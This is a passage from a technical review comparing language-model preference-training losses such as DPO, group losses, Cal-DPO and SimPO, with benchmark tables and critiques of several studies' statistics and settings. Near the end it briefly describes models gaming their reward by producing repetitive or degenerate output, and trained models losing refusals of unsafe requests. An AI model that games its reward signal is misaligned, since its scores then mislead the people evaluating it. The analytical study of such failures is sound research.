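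The two-pass method saves memory but needs an extra forward pass for each response. Processing the pairs in the all-pairs loss one after another also saves memory, but it is far slower. Eight preferred and eight dispreferred responses form 64 pairs, so the model would have to run forward and backward on 128 responses instead of 16. In measurements on the 7-billion-parameter model, the two-pass method used almost the same amount of memory for every group size and was only modestly slower than the simple implementation.

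### The fullest comparison

Leng and colleagues used this method to compare four group losses with DPO. Their prompts came from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset built for Olmo 3. Sixteen models, from Qwen3-0.6B to gpt-oss-120b, supplied the responses, and a reward model scored them. The eight highest-scoring responses to each prompt became the preferred set and the eight lowest-scoring the dispreferred set. For the largest model, each set had only four responses. All the preference losses included an NLL term and averaged log-probabilities over the response's length. DPO used one random response from each set.

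The table shows average scores on 15 tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following (13 for Gemma, which was too weak for the two AIME competitions):

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Supervised, preferred responses only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
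| Mean-margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Softmax | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

The group losses improved scores over random pairs by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the 7B model and by 1.0 to 3.1 points on the 32B model. They brought no improvement on Gemma, where only the softmax loss matched DPO.

Random pairs are a weak baseline, however, because anyone with 16 scored responses can just as easily pair the best with the worst. Doing so raised DPO's score by about 2 points on both OLMo models and cut the group losses' lead to between 0.4 and 1.5 points on the 7B model. On the 32B model, the softmax loss only tied with best-versus-worst DPO, and the mean-margin loss fell behind it. Leng and colleagues maintain that their conclusion still holds, and all-pairs and MPO did stay ahead on both models. But DPO could get most of the group losses' gain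 over random pairs by choosing the pair well.

The group runs on the 7B model also processed eight times as many responses as DPO in the same number of updates, and every preferred response contributed to the NLL term as well. No DPO run used an equal amount of compute. The fixed-time test of MPO suggests that training on groups might still outperform DPO at equal compute, but that test used a different model and smaller groups.

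### A gain mostly in mathematics

Six of the 15 tests are mathematical, and they account for most of the improvement. On the 7B model, the mathematics average rose from 46.5 with random-pair DPO to between 51.1 and 52.6 with the group losses. The average of the other nine tests was 49.8 with DPO and between 49.7 and 51.8 with the group losses. On the 32B model, the group losses raised the mathematics average by 4.9 to 7.0 points. Three of the four lowered the average of the other nine tests, and the fourth, all-pairs, raised it by 0.5 points.

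The way Leng and colleagues chose checkpoints may have contributed to this pattern. They tested each run on mathematics every 100 steps, then compared the checkpoint that did best with the last one and reported the better of the two. They did the same for DPO, so the procedure doesn't obviously favor the group losses, but it does favor checkpoints where a model is at its best in mathematics. It can't explain the whole gain, because at the last checkpoints the group losses at their best settings still averaged between 50.0 and 52.0 on the 7B model, compared with 48.3 for random-pair DPO.

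### Which loss, and which β

The four group losses performed similarly, and their ranking varied across models. All-pairs was best on both OLMo models but worst on Gemma, where softmax was best, and softmax was worst on the 7B model. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a point is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

This similarity appears only after tuning β for each loss. Leng and colleagues tried values from 2 to 15 on the smaller models. (These are large because the log-ratios are averages per token.) On the 7B model, the average scores were:

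| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-margin | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MPO | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| All-pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| Softmax | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

The mean-margin loss beats the others by more than 5 points at β = 15 but comes last at β = 2. The 32B runs used only β = 2, and the four losses rank in the same order there as in the left column of this table, so the mean-margin loss's poor result on the largest model may be due to the choice of β. Three of the losses also did best at the edge of the range of β values tested, so their best values may lie outside it.

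### How many responses are enough

Leng and colleagues trained the 7B model on smaller groups too, keeping the β that had worked best for each loss with 16 responses. With two responses, every group loss is ordinary DPO, so the top row uses the random-pair DPO runs at the same β:

| Responses per prompt | Mean-margin, β = 15 | MPO, β = 5 | All-pairs, β = 2 | Softmax, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
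| 2 (DPO) | 43.3 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| 4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| 16 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 50.9 |

Scores rise steadily up to eight responses. Going from eight to 16 doubles the computation but raises scores by only 0.3 points for all-pairs and 0.8 for MPO, and it lowers the softmax loss's score by 0.9. Leng and colleagues attribute the plateau to diminishing returns and added noise. The additional responses come from the middle of the ranking, where the reward model's ratings matter most and are least certain.

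The early part of the rise is less clear than it looks. The description of the method implies that the groups of four contained the two best and two worst responses. If so, the natural starting point is best-against-worst DPO, which scored 50.5 at β = 2. Under all-pairs, the score rose from there by 0.1 points with four responses and by 1.5 with 16. BBH, a set of reasoning problems, also has a large influence on some columns. Between four and eight responses, the mean-margin loss's score on BBH jumped from 50 to 72, which accounts for about a third of its total gain at that step. Other runs show similar jumps on BBH when β changes, so the jumps may have more to do with the format of the answers than with reasoning.

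### Collapse without the NLL term

The NLL term made a far larger difference than the choice of group loss. Leng and colleagues repeated the 7B runs without it at β = 2:

| Loss | Best mathematics checkpoint, no NLL term | Last checkpoint, no NLL term | Last checkpoint, with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Mean-margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
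| All-pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |

Without the term, the group losses improved the model for 200 or 300 steps and then made it much worse. By step 1,139, the mean-margin model scored zero on every mathematics, reasoning and coding test, while single-pair DPO had lost less than 3 points. When Gemma was trained without the term, even DPO ended below the untrained model (24.1 compared with 27.9), and the group losses ended lower still, between 8.6 and 17.5.

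The training curves point to likelihood displacement. Without the NLL term, the implicit reward of the preferred responses fell sharply under all four group losses, and adding the term largely prevented this. Group losses may be more vulnerable because they widen the margin more effectively. Even with the NLL term, all four reached larger margins than random-pair DPO at the same β. The all-pairs gradients were also smaller and steadier, as expected from averaging over pairs, and steadier gradients do more damage when they push in a harmful direction.

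These results don't show that group training always needs an NLL term. Leng and colleagues ran the offline test without the term only at β = 2, the smallest value they tried. At that value, a margin of 2 requires an average difference of 1 nat per token, or 300 nats for two 300-token responses, so the loss did little to keep the policy near its starting point. Gupta and colleagues trained MPO without an NLL term and report no collapse. Their β was also small, but they used at most half the learning rate and made only about 500 updates, with about 64,000 prompts in batches of 128. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have prevented collapse in the OLMo runs too.

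### Fresh responses in mathematics

Leng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own solutions to mathematics problems. The model wrote eight per problem, and a program checked the final answers. Average scores on six mathematics tests were:

| Loss | Without NLL term | With NLL term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Mean-margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
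| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

With the NLL term, training on groups of responses scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than DPO. Supervised training on only the correct solutions reached 43.1, so the wrong solutions were useful too. Without the NLL term, some runs again improved early and then collapsed. The table doesn't show this because it reports only the checkpoint from each run that scored best on mathematics, out of as many as 20.

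A program supplies the labels here, so neither a stronger reward model nor a better choice of pair by score can explain the gain. This makes it the cleanest evidence in the three studies that groups help, though the effect is small and DPO again processed fewer responses. The softmax loss led MPO by 2.4 to 2.9 points in the GraphDPO experiments by Liu and colleagues, but here MPO leads by 0.3 points with the NLL term and by 1.5 without it.

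### Why training on all pairs gave opposite results

All-pairs training did not improve results for Chen, He and colleagues and lowered scores in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, but it was the best method on both OLMo models. Chen, He and colleagues explain their result by noting that InfoNCA and NCA, unlike a sum of DPO losses, are guaranteed to reach the optimal policy under ideal conditions. The missing guarantee can't be the main reason, since the all-pairs loss that later did best on the OLMo models doesn't have one either.

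A more likely reason is that "all pairs" meant different things. The earlier experiments used every pair among four ranked responses, including pairs of nearly equal quality. With ratings of 4.8, 4.6, 3.0 and 1.5, the loss keeps pushing the top two responses apart, even though a slightly different judge might have reversed them. It also treats the response rated 3.0 as chosen when paired with the one rated 1.5. Leng and colleagues compared only responses from opposite sets and dropped prompts where the scores of the two sets overlapped. Averaged over all six pairs, the initial pushes on the four responses are +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25, so the loss barely moves the middle two. Averaged over the four pairs between the sets, they are +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

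The DPO baselines also differed. In the first study, DPO always used the best of the four responses as the chosen one. Using all six pairs weakens this advantage, because the best response is the chosen one in only half of them. The variant that paired the best response with each of the others kept the advantage, and people preferred its answers to DPO's 58% of the time, compared with 48% for the variant that used all six pairs. In the OLMo experiments, DPO drew random pairs from the same two sets that all-pairs used. All-pairs then has the same objective with less noise, so it would be surprising if it did worse.

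The NLL term may also matter. Neither of the earlier studies added one to its all-pairs loss, and without it the all-pairs run on OLMo-3-7B ended at 11.3. A direct test would train on UltraFeedback with and without the NLL term, using only pairs drawn from opposite sides of the mean rating. None of the three studies includes this test.

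## Comparisons of the variants under equal conditions

Most of the gains described so far come from the papers that introduced the winning method, which often compared it with baselines that used different labels, optimizers or settings. A few broader studies have compared many losses on the same model and data.

### Twenty losses on one arithmetic benchmark

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with 19 variants by training Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on each loss with five random seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own solutions to GSM8K training problems, and the trained models were also tested on GSM8K. All runs shared the same code, data and optimizer. The table shows eight of the 20 losses. Its last column gives the 95% interval for the difference from DPO, calculated from the reported means and spreads before correction for multiple comparisons.

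| Loss | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Difference from DPO, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +1.3 to +6.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | 1.80 | +0.8 to +6.9 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | −0.2 to +5.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | 1.58 | −0.5 to +5.3 |
| CPO | 51.43% | 1.57 | −1.2 to +4.6 |
| DPO | 49.76% | 2.27 | – |
| APO | 48.07% | 2.73 | −5.4 to +2.0 |
| SimPO | 38.23% | 2.12 | −14.7 to −8.3 |

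Among 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, which gives 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO at that threshold (Cal-DPO's p-value was 0.093), and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that plain DPO is safe to use, and that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about 1 percentage point.

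The experiment was too small to support that. With five runs per method and a threshold of 0.0026, a loss needs a true advantage of about 3.4 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of passing the test. The standard deviation between runs was typically about 2 points, so the advantage would have to be roughly 7 points. The design has about a 1% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, not the 80% that Li states. Even without the correction, an 80% chance would require a true difference of about 4 points. Cal-DPO's interval includes both zero gain and a gain twice as large as the one measured.

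Cal-DPO's scores varied less between runs than DPO's, but the difference is too small to establish that its training is more stable. DPO's standard deviation was 1.4 times Cal-DPO's, and with five runs each, the ratio would have to be about three to be significant at the 5% level.

The means give mixed evidence that protecting the probability of the chosen response helps on arithmetic, where it should help most. ORPO and CPO, which include a supervised term on the chosen response, and DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, which protect its probability in other ways, all scored higher than DPO. But IPO, which sets no target for the chosen response, did as well as Cal-DPO, and APO did worse than DPO. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the benchmark's reference solutions reached 54.4%, more than any of the 20 preference losses.

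### Seeds and default settings

Li discovered after the first experiments that the program had not used the random seed when shuffling the data, so repeated runs were identical. DPO had scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds. In the comparison of 20 losses, 12 ended with byte-identical training losses across all five seeds, yet the paper reports a spread in accuracy for all 20. Identical training should produce identical models, which should give identical answers if they always pick the most likely next token. It is therefore unclear what the reported spread measures, and every p-value depends on it.

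After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO averaged 49.1% and IPO 52.2%, and the 95% interval for the difference between these averages is roughly 1.5 to 4.8 points. The worst IPO run scored 2.4 points above the best DPO run. Three runs per method are few, but these are the cleanest data in the paper, and they suggest an effect of more than 1 point.

Li used default settings for each loss, reasoning that most people do the same. For SimPO, the paper lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which puts the threshold γ/β at 5 nats per token, ten times the ratio that SimPO's developers recommend. With these values, the gradient weight is 0.62 when there is no gap between the two responses and still 0.60 when the gap reaches 1 nat per token, so training pushes almost as hard on well-separated pairs as on unseparated ones. With the same γ and β = 1, the weight at that gap would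 have fallen to 0.38. SimPO's poor result may be due more to these settings than to the loss itself.

The paper also describes Cal-DPO's training as pathological because its loss ended between 10 and 45. Cal-DPO's squared terms are naturally large, however, so its loss can be much higher than a logistic loss without being alarming. If β was 0.1, as it was for DPO and IPO, the loss starts near 50.7. It falls to 45 when the log-ratios are about ±0.3 nats and to 10 when they are about ±2.8, so the reported losses would mean the policy was moving toward its targets of ±5. The β of 0.001 from the original Cal-DPO experiments doesn't fit, because the loss would then start at about 500,000 and could never fall to 45. So Li's runs are probably a rare test of Cal-DPO with targets that a model can reach.

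### Rankings that change with size and scoring

SimPO went from last place to first on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, scoring 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%), IPO (81.4%), KTO (80.2%) and supervised fine-tuning (76.4%). Li takes this as a warning that results from small models don't predict results from larger ones. This comparison did not include Cal-DPO or DPO-Positive, so their leads over DPO on small models may not hold at this size. The seed bug also affected these runs, so each score effectively comes from a single run.

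The reversal depends on the scoring rule. The scores above count only answers in the required format. Under a more lenient rule that extracts the number from the text, DPO leads with 85.0%, and SimPO falls to 81.0%, just ahead of supervised fine-tuning. The rule matters even more for the 3-billion-parameter model, which before training solved 62.9% of the problems under the lenient rule but only 10.7% under the strict one. In the original run, DPO raised the strict score by about 6 points, to 16.5%, and cut the lenient score by 20 points, to 42.9%.

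On MATH, five of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, although their GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points. Li infers that the choice of algorithm hardly matters outside the training task. But four of the five had trained for less than half an hour on a single processor, using only grade-school problems. Such short training may have changed the models too little to affect their scores on MATH's competition problems, whichever loss was used. A longer run on harder problems could still reveal differences between the methods.

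### Eight losses with tuned settings

Tuning each loss separately avoids unsuitable defaults but takes much more compute. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, used about 651 GPU-days for this. For each of eight losses, they tried at least six values of β, in most cases with three or four learning rates. For the chat experiments, they fine-tuned base models on 208,000 conversations and then trained them on the binarized UltraFeedback pairs. For an easier task, they used summaries of Reddit posts.

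Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the losses into two types. A pairwise loss, such as DPO, IPO or SimPO, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. A pointwise loss, such as Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-zero or ASFT, scores each response separately. ASFT raises the odds of the chosen response and lowers those of the rejected one. ORPO is also pairwise, but they moved its supervised part into a separate earlier stage and added a β to the remaining loss.

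The table shows win rates in percent. GPT-4o judged the summaries against reference summaries. The 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend 1.5 to 2 points on each side.

| Loss | Type | Summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Best β for the 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
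| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 0.0003 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 0.1 |

On summaries, seven of the losses were practically tied. On the 8B chat model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. If the type of loss made no difference, a perfect split like this would occur one time in 70 (p = 0.014), the lowest value that a test on eight methods can give. The same split appeared on Mistral-7B, on Arena-Hard and on both versions of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate. Results for a 3B chat model were mixed.

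Cal-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 5.0 points below IPO's on the 8B model (23.2% versus 28.2%) and 2.0 points below on Mistral-7B (22.5% versus 24.5%). In the original Cal-DPO experiments, by contrast, Cal-DPO beat both DPO and IPO in every comparison.

NCA's advantage in mathematics didn't reappear either. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on the mathematics part of UltraInteract, the dataset on which NCA had beaten DPO by 8 to 10 points. The pairwise losses matched or beat the pointwise ones. This suggests that a poorly chosen β for DPO caused at least part of the original gap.

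Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses to the prompts, some of which have higher average scores across responses than others. Pairwise losses don't depend on this average, but pointwise losses push the model to change it, which uses some of the capacity that could go toward pairs it still orders wrongly. The difference should therefore appear only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because on an easy task the model has capacity to spare, and on a very hard one it doesn't learn enough for this use of capacity to matter. This explanation fits the pattern across their models, and small controlled experiments support it. They leave open whether removing such prompt-level differences might itself be useful.

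### Targets that tuning put out of reach

The best β values suggest another interpretation of two of the pointwise losses. At β = 0.0003, Cal-DPO's targets are about ±1,667 nats, and at 0.003, the largest value tested on the Llama chat models, they are still about ±167. In the earlier example with log-ratios of +10 and −60, the upward and downward pushes would differ by only 3% at β = 0.0003, so the loss barely controls the overall level of the rewards.

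The same is true of NCA. Reaching its target of ln 2 would require a log-ratio of about 2,300 nats, and its pushes for the same pair are 0.249 and 0.248. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues' analysis, the gradients of several of these losses become parallel as β approaches zero.

At these settings, both losses act much like DPO with a constant gradient weight. For a pair that has reached a log-ratio margin of 300 nats, DPO at its best β would have reduced the gradient weight by 42%, which leaves more of the update for other pairs. Cal-DPO would have reduced its average gradient weight by 9%. This difference could explain the lower scores without involving prompt-level averages, although nobody has tested it directly.

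The study therefore provides little evidence about targets that a policy can reach, such as ±5 nats. The tuning may also have been incomplete, since APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best on the 8B model at the lowest learning rate in the search, and an even lower one might have helped them. None of the runs used the RMSprop optimizer or the higher learning rate from the original Cal-DPO experiments.

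### Training on fresh responses

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, the largest comparison by number of runs, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times, using 17 algorithms. They ran the same search for each algorithm, trying three values for each of three settings. Their DPO runs used new preferences collected during training, so the results don't transfer directly to training on a stored dataset.

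A 7-billion-parameter judge compared the best models with the supervised starting model on 200 prompts per task. The dialogue task used the Anthropic-HH data:

| Algorithm | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |
| SLiC | 48% | 52% |

With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points. IPO and DPO tied on summaries but could still differ modestly there. IPO's 18-point deficit on dialogue is too large to be explained by the random choice of prompts. A finite target for the margin evidently doesn't guarantee good results, even after tuning.

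The judge was right 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a model that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of comparisons, but GRPO won 75%. Perhaps the judge is more reliable when one answer is clearly better, or perhaps some feature of GRPO's answers biased the judge in their favor. The win rates are consistent with either explanation.

A smaller comparison gave a similar result to the large ones. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed a loss for their method of imitating individual users' writing. They chose DPO because IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat it on personalized reviews.

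No comparable independent study has tested group losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues excluded methods that use more than two responses, and MPO and InfoNCA are not among Li's 20 losses or Spangher and colleagues' 17 algorithms. The evidence on group losses comes from papers that propose a group method or a way to train one.

### Data effects and loss effects

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss fixed and varied the data, the reverse of the usual design. They trained eight models on five public preference datasets and on their own mixture, UltraMix. The table shows scores for two of the models. The average covers 14 benchmarks, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

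| Training data | Average, Llama-3.1-8B | Average, Qwen-2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama | TruthfulQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 50.09 | 56.55 | 76.19 | 46.84 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 | 79.48 | 56.78 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.09 | 58.52 | 81.96 | 52.26 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 | 78.47 | 50.26 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 | 76.88 | 47.43 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 | 76.35 | 56.15 |
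| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 | 82.48 | 63.32 |

Across the eight models, the best of the five public datasets beat the worst by 1.9 to 5.2 points on average. The four group losses in the OLMo-3-7B experiments were only about a point apart on a similar average when each used its best β. This suggests that someone using DPO with UltraFeedback might gain more from changing the dataset than from changing the loss.

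On single benchmarks, it is less clear that the choice of data matters more than the choice of loss. Llama's GSM8K score varied by 5.6 points across the five public datasets, while scores varied by 8.1 points across the losses Li tested, even with SimPO and AlphaPO excluded. The two ranges can't be compared closely because the models and settings were so different. A proper comparison would vary several losses and several datasets in one experiment, which none of these studies did.

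The data effect also reflects more than quality. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and the binarized version of UltraFeedback has 61,000, so the larger datasets may also have given the models more training. UltraMix outperforms TuluDPO with fewer pairs (190,000), but its lead is probably somewhat inflated, because its developers revised it twice after seeing weak results on particular benchmarks and then reported scores on the same benchmarks.

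They found that a separate reward model agreed with only 70% to 80% of the recorded preferences in four of the five public datasets, including UltraFeedback. Either the label or the reward model may be wrong in a given case, but a loss that treats every label as certain clearly overstates the labels' reliability. By comparison, Cal-DPO's assumed win rate of 73% looks reasonable as an average.

### What win rates miss

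Win rates are averages over ordinary prompts, so they are a poor way to find rare failures. If a loss made 1% of answers dangerous or nonsensical, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 would fall by at most one percentage point, which is about the size of its standard error.

Models can also score well despite repetitive or strange behavior. Spangher and colleagues found that some of their models earned high rewards while producing nearly the same output every time, and one summary only repeated the fragment "increa" until the text ended. Length correction doesn't solve this. Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, a newsletter on language-model training, describes PPO-trained models that scored well on length-controlled AlpacaEval but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

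These comparisons are also partly circular, because GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, and models from the same family judge AlpacaEval 2 and usually Arena-Hard. A loss that fits the training labels more closely may win partly by matching that family's preferences. Tests with definite answers avoid this problem, though Li's results show that they can end up measuring format.

None of these comparisons shows which loss makes a model safer or more honest. Li tested mathematics and general reasoning, and Gorbatovski and colleagues tested chat, summaries and mathematics. Spangher and colleagues used dialogue data with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but a single reward model produced the score, so a model could raise its score by becoming more helpful without becoming less harmful.

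TruthfulQA comes closest to a test of honesty, but Djuhera and colleagues used it to compare datasets under a single loss. The scores are difficult to interpret even for that comparison. Training on only code raised Llama's score by 9.3 points and Qwen's by 0.5, and it is hard to see why code would make a model more truthful.

This gap matters because the clearest harm from likelihood displacement was a loss of refusals in models that DPO was meant to make safer. An AlpacaEval score would hardly have reflected that loss. A controlled test could repeat the refusal experiment with Cal-DPO, NCA and the group losses, tune each one separately, and count how often the trained models comply with unsafe requests.
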